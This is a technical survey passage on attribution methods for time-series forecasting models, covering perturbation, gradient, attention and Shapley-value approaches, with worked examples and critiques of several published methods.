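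Direct comparisons on forecasts don't settle which simple method is best. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several on one trained forecaster. A method scores higher when deleting its top-ranked inputs changes the forecast a lot and deleting all the others changes it little. On two datasets from electricity transformers, replacing short blocks of neighbouring values scored 0.82 and 0.64, while integrated gradients scored 0.57 and 0.55. On weather data, integrated gradients did better, scoring 0.77 against 0.70 for replacement. A random ranking scored about −0.6 throughout, so both methods found many inputs that mattered to the forecast.

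### Confusing when with which

With several input variables, a score has to identify both a time and a variable, and the simple methods are much better at identifying the time. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial classification data with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They planted the signal in known cells by adding a constant for one class and subtracting it for the other. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks to more than 95% accuracy, then compared the scores from about ten methods with the planted cells.

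Most combinations of a network and a method failed to recover the cells. The scores typically highlighted the right time steps but were high for nearly every variable at those steps, whether or not it carried any signal. The architecture mattered more than the scoring method, and the LSTM's deletion curves were hard to tell apart from those of random scores. The scores became accurate when the researchers fed the same data to a convolutional network as one series, or to an ordinary image network as a picture. Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mathematical cause open.

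This is fairly good news for scoring the lags of a single series, where there are no other variables to confuse. In a model with a dozen inputs, though, a map that highlights "temperature at lag 7" may be pointing to the wrong variable.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores times and variables separately. It starts from any existing method that produces a map of scores $R$, and proceeds as follows:

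1. For each time step $t$, set all variables at that step to zero and compute the map again. The time score is the total change over the whole map, $\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} |R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X_{\text{without } t})|$.
2. For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and compute the map again. The variable's score is again the total change in the map.
3. Multiply the time score by the variable's score.

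The printed algorithm differs from this description in step 2, where it sets the variable to zero at every time step, not only at the step in question. A variable would then have the same score at all times, so the final map could not show one variable mattering early and another late. A reimplementation should mask only the cell for that variable and time step.

Rescaling plain gradients of a convolutional network raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 when the signal was in a fixed block, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when the block moved. The rescaled gradients did better than the other methods in the comparison but are still far from a reliable map. Rescaling also takes a lot of computation, because 50 time steps and 50 variables can require 2,550 additional maps.

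Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, cut the cost by measuring changes in the forecast and dropping the underlying map altogether. For each lag $l$, their method replaces all variables with random values and records the absolute change in the forecast, $\Delta_l$, which it then normalises. For each variable $j$ at that lag, it replaces only that cell and records $\Delta_{j,l}$. The final score is the product

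$$\phi_{j,l} = \Delta_{j,l} \times \Delta_l.$$

This takes one run per lag and one per cell, or 576 runs for 96 lags and five variables. With an iTransformer, a recent transformer for forecasting, WinTSR took about 6 minutes, while the original rescaling took about 1,000 minutes. Across all experiments, WinTSR was 32 to 367 times faster than the original rescaling.

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on five models. The tasks were forecasting electricity use and road traffic over the next 24 hours and predicting hospital deaths. WinTSR had the best average rank on all three, at 1.4, 1.4 and 2.4. Plain single replacement came second each time, at 2.6, 2.8 and 3.6, ahead of much more elaborate methods. Integrated gradients gave inconsistent results. For the iTransformer's electricity forecasts, deleting the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the forecast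 more than deleting any other method's top inputs, but keeping only those inputs reproduced the forecast worse than keeping any other method's.

For a single series, WinTSR ranks the lags in the same order as single replacement. Replacing all variables at a lag is then the same as replacing the one variable, so the product is a rescaled square of the single-replacement score. In the running example, with a reference of 100, the absolute changes of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.2 become 5.76, 0.09 and 0.04 before normalisation. These scores lose their signs and are no longer in the units of the forecast. WinTSR's gain over single replacement in the benchmark must therefore come from separating variables, which is where Ismail and colleagues found the problem.

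Other researchers have built scores from probabilities. In *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2023) study models that return a probability distribution over futures and, for common distributions, derive a formula for identifying which observed time steps are salient in the model's forecast. In *What's Past is Prologue*, Frost, Förster and Klier (2025) propose PROTIME, a probability-based method that works on any model and highlights the most important past values and their impact on the forecast. They applied it to sales forecasts and tested the explanations in a randomised online experiment with 240 people, who saw benefits in them. Few methods in this field are tested with users. But people can find an explanation helpful even when its scores are wrong, so such an experiment can't replace checking the scores against the model.

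### Explaining a change since the previous forecast

People who watch a forecast every day often want to know why it has moved. Subtracting yesterday's scores from today's seems the obvious approach, but for many methods the result has no clear meaning. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, instead define a new function on the slightly longer stretch of data that covers both windows,

$$g = f(\text{new window}) - f(\text{old window}),$$

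and apply the scoring method to $g$. This let them adapt 14 existing methods. Subtracting scores does give the right answer for methods that are linear in the model and whose scores add up to the forecast difference, as long as the reference stays fixed. Integrated gradients is one of them.

In the running example, suppose the value before 98 was 95. The previous window was then 95, 98, 101 and its forecast was 99.5. The new forecast is 102.5, a rise of 3. With a reference of 100, the scores are:

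| Observation | Score in the old forecast | Score in the new forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | not yet observed | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 101 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 98 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 95 | −0.5 | out of the window | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

Most of the rise comes from the new observation, but half a unit comes from the low value 95 leaving the window. A list of scores for today's forecast can't show this because 95 is no longer among the lags. The contribution of 101 fell by half because it moved from lag 1 to lag 2, although the value itself didn't change. Kim and colleagues prove that the change in the forecast always splits into three parts, which come from new values entering the window, old values leaving it, and changes in the effect of values that appear in both windows.

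They also propose SWING, a variant of integrated gradients that uses the window one step earlier as the reference and follows a path through real past windows, so fewer of the model's inputs are artificial. In a hospital monitoring task, removing the 50 highest-scoring points at each time step produced a cumulative change in the output about 1.8 times as large with SWING as with ordinary integrated gradients. WinIT came second on that measure and beat SWING on another. If the example series stood at 92 before 95, SWING would split the same rise of 3 into 2.7 for 104, 0.45 for 101, nothing for 98 and −0.15 for 95. The score for 95 is now negative only because the reference is different.

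All of these experiments used classifiers, which repeatedly estimate a patient's present risk. With forecasts, someone might ask about two different changes. The rise from 99.5 to 102.5 compares forecasts for two different dates, but a planner may care more about the revision for one date. The old window's second forecast step, made recursively, was 99.8, and the new window's first step gives 102.5 for the same date. This revision of 2.7 comes entirely from the latest value, which was 104 when the model had predicted 99.5, because 0.6 times the difference of 4.5 is 2.7. The method of Kim and colleagues can handle either comparison if the analyst defines $g$ accordingly, so the explanation should state which one it covers.

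### Attention weights

A transformer already computes attention weights for every window, and these could serve as scores. For each position, the weights are positive, add up to 1 and determine how much the model takes from every other position. Kreuzer and colleagues list the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a 2021 forecasting model, among the algorithms that come with their own explanations. Besides providing attention over time, it weights each input variable by its relative importance.

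Attention weights equal the gradients in the special case of the three-lag model, which is a kind of attention with fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 applied directly to the raw values. In a real transformer, each weight multiplies a transformed version of the value, so a weight of 0.6 on lag 1 contributes nothing if the transformation maps lag 1 to zero. After the first layer, each position also holds a mixture of information from other positions, so a high weight on position 7 may reflect information from lag 20. The weights also have no sign, and changing a lag changes the weights themselves. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* cites papers from 2019 onwards on whether attention weights are faithful explanations, and describes the question as still contested.

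The forecasting results mostly support the sceptics. Zheng and colleagues scored the built-in explanations of the Temporal Fusion Transformer at −1.48 and −0.35 on the two transformer datasets and +0.42 on weather. A negative score means that keeping the top-ranked inputs failed to preserve the model's own forecast. However, they scored each built-in explanation on its own model and used a different model for integrated gradients and replacement, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The test also favours models that rely on few inputs. DLinear, a linear model whose attributions are exact because they come from its weights, scored only 0.39 on one of the datasets.

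Attention seems more useful when combined with gradients. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that weights the attention maps by their gradients before adding them up. It beat integrated gradients in four of six pairings of a model with a clinical task, and ran about 15 times faster. The tasks were classifications, such as predicting death in hospital. The results are evidence that attention contains useful information, but not that a plot of the raw weights shows it, because the study didn't test raw weights.

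Another response is to redesign the model so that its attention weights better match the important lags. Ordinary self-attention sets these weights by comparing parts of the input with each other. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (Delibasoglu and Heintz, 2025) presents CrossScaleNet, which instead compares patches of the input with a preliminary forecast from another time scale. A patch gets a high weight if it resembles that forecast.

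To test this, the researchers generated eight series with known important lags, such as lags 71 to 77 in one and lags 1 to 15 in another. Judged by eye, CrossScaleNet's attention maps highlighted roughly the right regions, though not always the exact lags. The Temporal Fusion Transformer did poorly on two series and better on the rest. The iTransformer's maps didn't show the important lags, which is unsurprising because its attention compares whole variables rather than time steps.

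On real data the advantage was less consistent. For hourly electricity use, deleting the top 10% of time steps had a larger effect for CrossScaleNet (0.167) than for the iTransformer (0.132) or the patch-based transformer PatchTST (0.101). At 50%, the effect was larger for the iTransformer (0.496) than for CrossScaleNet (0.430). On air-pollution data at 50%, PatchTST was better both when deleting the top-ranked steps and when keeping only those. A recovery score on the planted lags would be more convincing than a comparison by eye, since the correct lags are known.

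Zheng and colleagues go further by letting the displayed selection restrict the forecast. Their model, IB-Forecast, first subtracts the window's average level and a learned seasonal pattern. It then divides the remainder into patches, opens a gate for about 14% to 20% of them and predicts the remaining variation from those patches alone. Its gates scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on their test, the best result on all three datasets, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those of leading black-box models.

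The guarantee is limited, though, because a lag behind a closed gate can still change the forecast. Every value in the window helps set the average level, which the model adds back at the end, and the part of the network that sets the gates takes all the patches as input. If a series mostly stays near its recent level, that level makes up most of the forecast, and the gates don't explain that part.

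### NVExplain and changes in the embedding

NVExplain, the method of Li and colleagues that produces a score for every pairing of a lag with a forecast step, relies on a different internal signal. Many networks turn a window into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, before they compute a forecast. NVExplain works from how much the embedding changes as the window moves forward:

1. Slide the window along the series one step at a time and record the embedding $Z_\tau$ of each window.
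2. Measure the distance between neighbouring embeddings, $m_\tau = \lVert Z_{\tau+1} - Z_\tau \rVert$. Li and colleagues call this semantic flow.
3. For lag $j$ and forecast step $h$, add up the most recent changes, giving less weight to older ones:

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}.$$

4. For each forecast step, convert the sums into positive scores that add up to 1.

The constant $s_h$ grows with the forecast step, so older changes get more weight in distant forecasts. An optional last stage creates realistic variations of the window and fits a simple linear model to the network's forecasts for those variations.

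Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model. They replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset's mean. A forecast step passed if this changed the forecast by more than a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags did. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed for data on electricity transformers (ETTh1), exchange rates, influenza-like illness (ILI) and weather. TimeSHAP is a method based on Shapley values.

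| Dataset | NVExplain, embedding changes | NVExplain with linear stage | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Attention weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 99.1 | 96.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 21.8 | 13.9 |
| Exchange | 88.9 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 13.3 | 17.3 |
| ILI | 67.1 | 50.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Weather | 96.3 | 72.1 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 7.4 |

On these figures, embedding changes were best or tied for best on three datasets and did worse than integrated gradients on the illness data. They took 2 seconds on ETTh1, compared with 20 for TimeSHAP and 52 for integrated gradients. Attention weights did worse than random on two datasets. The linear stage, which should make the explanation easier to read, lowered the pass rate in every case.

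The formula, however, casts doubt on what the test measured. Distances and weights are never negative, so adding a term can never lower the sum. Suppose the last three changes in the embedding, newest first, are 5, 1 and 3, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The sums for lags 1, 2 and 3 are then 5, 5.5 and 6.25. The final conversion keeps this order, so the oldest lag in any window would score at least as high as every other lag. That contradicts the paper's map for the weather data, in which the scores concentrate on recent lags.

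Perhaps $j$ counts from the oldest lag, in which case the latest lag always ranks first. Whichever way $j$ counts, the ranking is the same for every model, dataset and forecast step, and the embeddings affect only how steeply the scores rise or fall. Unless the software uses a different formula from the printed one, the pass rates therefore measure how well a fixed ranking performs. If recent lags come first, the method just picks the latest lags, which can be done without embeddings.

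The comparison includes a random ranking but not one that puts the latest lags first, so it can't rule this out. Such a ranking should do well on exchange rates, where the latest value is hard to beat as a forecast. The paper also doesn't give the number of replaced lags, the thresholds for a pass or the constants $s_h$, which makes it hard to rerun the test with the missing ranking added.

Scoring each lag by its own change in the embedding, without the running sum, would make the order depend on the data, but it wouldn't fix the treatment of the horizon. The distances $m_\tau$ are the same for all forecast steps, and the step enters only through the preset constant $s_h$. If a model uses lag 13 for step 12 and lag 10 for step 15, as the electricity model in the Darts tutorial did, NVExplain cannot detect this. Even the three-lag model doesn't fit the preset pattern. Its weight on lag 1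 rises from 0.60 at step 1 to 0.66 at step 2, while a growing $s_h$ implies that older values gain influence. The smooth decay in the formula produces a smooth map whatever the model does, although Li and colleagues present that smoothness as a sign of readability.

A change in the embedding is also an imperfect measure of a lag's influence. Sliding the window by one step drops the oldest of the 512 values, shifts the other 511 and adds a new one, so the distance between embeddings reflects all three changes. And a value can change the embedding a lot in ways that the final layer ignores.

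Single replacement avoids these problems. It covers the same 128 lags in 129 runs of the model, about as many as it takes to compute the embeddings for 128 changes. Each of the 9,216 scores comes from an actual change in the forecast for the step it describes.

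## Dividing a forecast among lags with Shapley values

Replacing one lag at a time can miss an influential lag if its neighbour holds nearly the same value and the model can use either. Shapley values avoid this by also measuring each lag's effect when other lags are missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a forecast, the players are the lags, and the winnings are the difference between the real forecast and the reference forecast.

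### Restoring lags in every order

To calculate Shapley values, start with every lag at its reference value, restore the real values one at a time, and record how much the forecast changes at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order. A lag's Shapley value is the average of the changes it caused. If $v(S)$ is the forecast when the lags in the set $S$ have their real values and the others have their reference values, the Shapley value of lag $i$ among $n$ lags is

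$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the lags in $S$ come before lag $i$.

Take the earlier model that predicts the larger of two lags, with both lags at 104 and a reference of 100, where single replacement gives both a score of zero. There are only two orders for the Shapley calculation:

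| Order of restoring | Change from lag 1 | Change from lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag 1, then lag 2 | +4 | 0 |
| Lag 2, then lag 1 | 0 | +4 |
| Average | +2 | +2 |

Each lag gets a score of 2, and the scores add up to the full difference of 4. If lag 2 is 101 instead, the scores are 3.5 for lag 1 and 0.5 for lag 2. Single replacement gives 3 and 0 in that case, and integrated gradients gives 4 and 0.

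The scores always add up in this way. In any order, the changes lead from the reference forecast to the real one, so their sum is the difference between the two, and averaging over orders doesn't alter that:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Equal sharing can make individual scores small in long windows. If ten lags are all at 104 and the model predicts the largest, each lag scores only 0.4. An analyst looking for one big score could conclude that nothing in the window mattered much, so it's worth adding up the scores of neighbouring lags before deciding.

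Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total; a lag that never changes the output scores zero; two lags with identical effects score the same; and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. These conditions don't help the analyst choose between a reference value of 100 and one of 104, because they take $v$ as given, and $v$ already depends on that choice.

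### The closed form for an autoregression

For an autoregression, nobody needs to go through the orders. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, derive the result as follows. The forecast is a constant plus a sum of terms $w_k x_k$, each a weight times a lag. Restoring lag $i$ changes its own term from $w_i x'_i$ to $w_i x_i$ and leaves all the other terms alone. The change is therefore the same whichever lags came before, and so is the average:

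$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

This is the weight × (value − reference) rule from the earlier sections. In the running example, with a reference of 100, it gives the lags +2.4, +0.3 and −0.2, from newest to oldest. Restoring the newest lag first moves the forecast from 100 to 102.4, then 102.7, then 102.5. Restoring the oldest first moves it from 100 to 99.8, then 100.1, then 102.5. Each lag changes the forecast by the same amount in both orders.

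The rule also works for later forecast steps if the analyst uses the weights for that step. At step 2, the weights on the original lags are 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06, so the scores are +2.64, +0.28 and −0.12. They sum to 2.8, the difference between the second forecast, 102.8, and 100. If the reference is a sample of past windows instead of one value, the sample's average replaces $x'_i$. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) gives this version for vector autoregressions, which predict several series from each other's lags.

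Integrated gradients and single replacement give the same scores for a linear model, so a linear model can't show which method is best, but it is a good test of software. Zhao and colleagues checked their estimator on the linear forecaster DLinear and recovered its exact scores on three real datasets.

### A moving-average formula that doesn't hold in general

Villani and colleagues also give a formula for moving-average models, and its proof contains an error. A moving-average model forecasts from its own recent errors, which statisticians call shocks. With one past shock, the model is

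$$y_t = \alpha + \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Scoring the lags requires first expressing the past shock in terms of observed values. The proof replaces $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ with $y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}$, the latest change in the series. But a shock is the difference between a value and its forecast, so it equals the latest change only if the forecast for $y_{t-1}$ was $y_{t-2}$, as in a persistence forecast. A moving-average model generally forecasts something else.

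The correct step is to write $\varepsilon_{t-1} = y_{t-1} - \alpha - \gamma\,\varepsilon_{t-2}$, substitute the same expression for $\varepsilon_{t-2}$, and continue. If $\gamma$ is between −1 and 1, the forecast becomes

$$\alpha + \gamma\,(y_{t-1}-\alpha) - \gamma^2 (y_{t-2}-\alpha) + \gamma^3 (y_{t-3}-\alpha) - \dots$$

This is an autoregression with infinitely many lags, so the closed form for autoregressions applies to its weights.

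The error can change the sign of a score. Suppose $\alpha$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, so the forecast is $\alpha$ minus half of the latest shock. The window is again 98, 101, 104, and all earlier values were 100. The three shocks, oldest first, are −2, 0 and 4, and the forecast is 100 − 2 = 98.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | −2 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 98 |
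| Scores with first differences | −2 | +0.5 | 0 | 98.5 |

The second row uses the coefficients from the proof. The formula as stated also gives some of these coefficients the wrong sign, and the paper's results for mixed models (ARMA and VARMAX) build on that formula. The result for pure autoregressions isn't affected.

Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, compare their relevance scores with the lag weights in a model's infinite autoregressive form. They simulated an ARMA model whose autoregressive part skips lag 2. The moving-average part gives lag 2 a weight in the infinite form, where the weights on the first three lags are 0.60, 0.28 and −0.70. Their scores ranked lags 1 and 3 highest for both an automatically selected ARMA model and a neural network.

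### The cost, and sampling orders to reduce it

Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of real and reference values, which is $2^n$ runs for $n$ lags. Three lags need 8 runs, 24 lags need about 17 million, and a window of 512 lags needs far too many to compute.

The simplest remedy is to sample some of the orders at random. Each order takes $n + 1$ model runs and gives one change for every lag. Averaging a lag's changes over the sampled orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The scores still add up exactly however few orders are sampled, so the analyst can't use a correct sum to judge whether the sample is large enough.

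Running each sampled order backwards as well improves the estimate with little extra effort. Any two lags are restored in one sequence in the original order and in the opposite sequence in its reverse, so if lags interact only in pairs, averaging the two orders gives exact Shapley values. This is true of the model that predicts the larger of two lags, whose only two orders are each other's reverse. With three-way interactions, some error remains. For example, if a model adds 1 to its forecast only when all three lags have their real values, each lag's true score is 1/3, but the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give scores of 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

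Zhao and colleagues compared paired orders with an equal number of independent orders. For an LSTM trained on electricity-transformer data, the relative error was 6% with one pair and 36% with two independent orders. For a transformer network trained on exchange rates, both errors exceeded 160%, and the paired error was still 36% after 32 pairs. The number of orders needed depends on the model, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with new random orders and check whether the ranking holds.

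KernelSHAP samples combinations of lags instead of orders in which to add them. It fits a linear regression to the model's output, with one on-off variable for each lag, and uses the coefficients as scores. The regression gives the most weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the lags present. Villani and colleagues warn that in long windows some of these weights become too small for a computer to represent.

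### Scoring blocks of lags

Treating several lags as one unit cuts the cost exponentially. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, apply this to the distant past. They explained a recurrent network that detects takeovers of bank accounts from a customer's logins, transactions and changes of settings. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the sequence into an older block and a recent block, starting with only the latest event in the recent one.
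2. Compute the exact Shapley values of the two blocks, which takes four combinations.
3. If the older block's score is below a threshold, keep it as a single unit. Otherwise, move one more event into the recent block and repeat.
4. Score the recent events individually, with the older block as one extra unit.

The median sequence had about 139 events. With a threshold of 0.025, the median number of units fell to 14, and the share of sequences short enough for exact values rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still a wide spread for ranking individual events.

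The latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score on average, so most of the score came from the customer's history. In one case the latest transaction contributed almost nothing, because a settings change, a login and two earlier transactions already indicated fraud.

Grouping older lags into one block works best when influence fades with age. If a load forecaster relied on the same hour last week, the older block's score would stay high until the dividing line reached lag 168, leaving few lags to group. The block can also score low because two old values push the forecast in opposite directions and their effects cancel.

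WindowSHAP and ShapTime divide the whole window into blocks of time. Prior Labs, which developed the pretrained forecaster TabPFN-TS, demonstrates a similar method on German electricity prices, mapping how groups of inputs raised or lowered the forecast in successive periods. *GroupSegment-SHAP* chooses its blocks from the data, using statistical tests for related variables and for changes over time. Choosing blocks can take longer than scoring them. In a speed test by Zhao and colleagues, GroupSegment-SHAP needed the fewest runs of the model but took 64 seconds, while a method that scored every value separately took half a second.

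Some tools then spread a block's score over its time points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) divides the score by the block's length, so the total stays the same. In the running example, a block of lags 1 and 2 scores 2.7, so each lag gets 1.35. Their separate scores are 2.4 and 0.3. The even split is only a way to display the result and isn't evidence that the two lags matter equally.

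### Surrogate models and fast exact methods

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values quickly for models made of decision trees. *TsSHAP* makes it usable with any forecaster by training a tree model to imitate that forecaster. The method records what the forecaster would have predicted at each past point in the series, then trains the tree model to reproduce those predictions from readable inputs such as recent lags, the value a year earlier, rolling averages, the month and holidays. TreeSHAP then computes how much each input contributed to the tree model's predictions.

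The method's software documentation, which confusingly also calls it TimeSHAP, gives a retail example. The forecast for one date is 5,029 units, 2,580 above the average. A discount and high sales in the previous period raise the forecast, and the value from 104 periods earlier lowers it. The documentation also describes the main drawback, that some forecasters need retraining at nearly every point in the history.

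Two features of this design make its lag scores hard to interpret. The input for the previous period's sales overlaps with the average of the last three periods, so the average can receive some of the credit for the latest value's influence. The tree model also forecasts recursively, so from step 2 onwards its newest input is a forecast. In the three-lag model, the inputs for step 2 are 102.5, 104 and 101, and their scores are +1.5, +1.2 and +0.1. These add up to the correct 2.8, but more than half of that total is assigned to 102.5, which is a forecast. Tracing this forecast's score back to the observed lags gives the total scores above of +2.64, +0.28 and −0.12.

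*Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) uses a tree surrogate to explain a combination of many forecasters. It deliberately includes few lags so that the scores don't become diluted, and it tests how faithful the scores are. An optional step rescales the scores to add up to the original forecast, but this doesn't fix a surrogate that relies on the wrong lag.

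*TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025) presents a fast, exact form of Shapley values for time-series classification and regression that needs no surrogate. As with any exact method, the result is exact only for the chosen units and reference value.

### A forecaster built to be explained

In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues build a new model, SHAPformer, rather than finding a faster way to explain an existing one. SHAPformer is a transformer that can forecast with inputs missing. During training, each day of past load and each additional variable has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the network learns to forecast from the rest. To explain a forecast, the software hides every combination of input groups.

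The model reads 168 hours of electricity load and predicts the next 168. Its inputs form 13 groups: seven past days of load and six other variables, such as temperature and the day of the week. That makes 8,192 combinations, few enough to run them all. The method first divides credit between the whole load history and the other variables, then divides the history's share among the seven days. (This two-stage version is known as Owen values.)

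| | Load data | Price data | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer, exact | 0.60 s | 0.73 s | 21.9 s |
| Ordinary transformer, blocks of inputs | 3.5 s | 5.9 s | 7.8 s |
| Ordinary transformer, every input separately | 484 s | 789 s | 1,124 s |

The times are for explaining one forecast, and the last two rows use ten sampled orders and their reverses. SHAPformer was about 800 to 1,000 times faster than scoring inputs separately on the real data, and 50 times faster on the artificial data. Most of the gain comes from grouping, which by itself made the explanations more than 130 times faster. Each additional group doubles the number of combinations, so the advantage shrinks as the window grows. On the artificial data, which has 14 groups and needed a larger network, sampling blocks was faster than SHAPformer.

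SHAPformer was about as accurate as the ordinary transformer. Its typical error on German load data was 266 megawatts, compared with 263 for the ordinary transformer, and it predicted electricity prices more accurately. SHAPformer took 13 times as long to train on the load data.

In SHAPformer's explanations, past load is the most important input to the load forecasts, followed by the day of the week and the hour. For a forecast made in mid-December, low load on the last two observed days lowered the predictions for days 3 to 7. Methods that explained the ordinary transformer gave much less importance to past load and more to the calendar. Both explanations could be right, because the two networks may have learned to use different inputs that carry much of the same information, such as the hour of the day and last week's load at that hour.

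On artificial data, SHAPformer's importance scores were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for the next best method. However, Hertel and colleagues computed the correct scores from the process that generated the data, accounting for dependence between inputs, so an accurate explanation of a network that had learned a different rule would count as wrong. They argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data. The method seems closer to conditional replacement, because a network that forecasts from the remaining inputs can use them to fill in for the hidden ones. On the load data, SHAPformer's scores varied by 1.6 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.4 to 0.75 for the sampling methods.

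### Orders that respect time

Ordinary Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which the lags can be restored, even though yesterday's value comes before today's. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow some orders to count more than others. The scores still add up to the same total, but two lags with identical effects no longer need to have equal scores. For a single series with $n$ lags, restoring values strictly from oldest to newest leaves just one order, so the calculation evaluates $n + 1$ sets of lags instead of $2^n$.

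When the model predicts the larger of two lags and both are 104, this order gives all the credit, 4, to lag 2 and none to lag 1, because the older lag's value was known first. In the running example, the order makes no difference as long as missing lags take a fixed reference value.

Frye and colleagues, however, use conditional replacement, which makes even a linear model's scores depend on the order in which lags are restored. In the earlier example of a persistence forecast with two correlated lags, restoring the older lag first gives 0.9 to lag 2 and 3.1 to lag 1. Weighting both orders equally gives them 0.45 and 3.55.

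One test of the method used a network that recognises epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. Time-ordered scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of 10. The last 153 steps therefore add little accuracy once the first 25 are known, though the network may still use them. Adding up the scores for the first part of the signal also gave a good estimate of the accuracy of new networks trained only on that part.

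A forecaster may find the opposite order more useful. Restoring the newest lag first and working backwards shows how much each older lag adds beyond the more recent ones, which helps in deciding how long the window should be.

The main weakness of fixed orders is that they can create differences that aren't in the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that adding a causal link of zero strength can change the scores. If two unrelated inputs each score 2, declaring that one causes the other could change the scores to 4 and 0. The paper still considers asymmetric scores a reasonable choice when causes follow a clear order in time, as lags do. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds a different inconsistency: when an input's influence runs through another variable, the input may or may not keep its credit, depending on whether the target is the effect or the cause.

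With several variables, following time order still leaves many possible orders, because the variables within each time step can come in any order. Three variables over 24 steps allow $6^{24}$ orders. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows that computing exact asymmetric Shapley values is sometimes feasible where computing ordinary ones is not, and gives a way to sample the permitted orders with equal probability when it isn't.

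Villani and colleagues propose time-consistent Shapley values, which score whole variables instead of single lags. They compute each variable's score for the full window, then fix the oldest part at its real values, recompute the score for the rest, and repeat with a longer fixed part. The drop from one score to the next is the credit for the newly fixed time step. For $W$ lags of $N$ variables, this involves $W \times 2^N$ combinations instead of $2^{WN}$.

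With only one variable, the procedure is the same as restoring lags from oldest to newest, so it favours older copies in the same way. On household electricity data, time-consistent scores differed strikingly from the KernelSHAP-style scores and had larger spikes. The correct scores weren't known, so the experiment can't show which method was better.

The same paper suggests finding events with a lasting influence by adding up each observation's scores over every forecast whose window contains it. In the running example, the observation 101 scores 0.6 as lag 1, 0.3 as lag 2 and 0.1 as lag 3. Its total is 1, the same as its distance from the reference, because the three weights add up to 1.

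### TempShap and signals that appear twice

TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues released in October 2026, scores every variable at every lag by how much it reduces the squared error. This produces a large table with a score for each combination of forecast, forecast step, variable and lag. Averaging the absolute scores over forecasts and steps shows how much each variable matters at each lag.

To test these profiles, the researchers generated data in which one variable mattered only at positions 8 to 11 of a 24-step window and another only at positions 16 to 19, counting from 0 at the oldest step. TempShap estimated the centres of these ranges as 9.7 and 17.0, compared with true values of 9.5 and 17.5, and ranked the two variables above the other six. In a smaller case with 12 values, where all 4,096 combinations could be evaluated, its estimate of the centre matched the exact one.

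Cardenas and colleagues, who also score lags by error, got a similar result for a single series. They simulated an autoregression with weights of 0.4, 0 and −0.5 on lags 1, 2 and 3, and both a statistical model and an LSTM gave lags 1 and 3 the highest scores. When a lag is missing, their preferred method fills it with the model's own one-step forecast, which keeps the window plausible.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with two noisy copies of one signal also shows how TempShap differs from removing one value at a time. The pair's joint value is the rise in error when both copies are missing. The table gives the percentage of this value that each method credited to the two copies together, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

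| Correlation between copies | TempShap | Removing one value at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104 ± 8 | 50 ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109 ± 10 | 42 ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72 ± 47 | 84 ± 32 |

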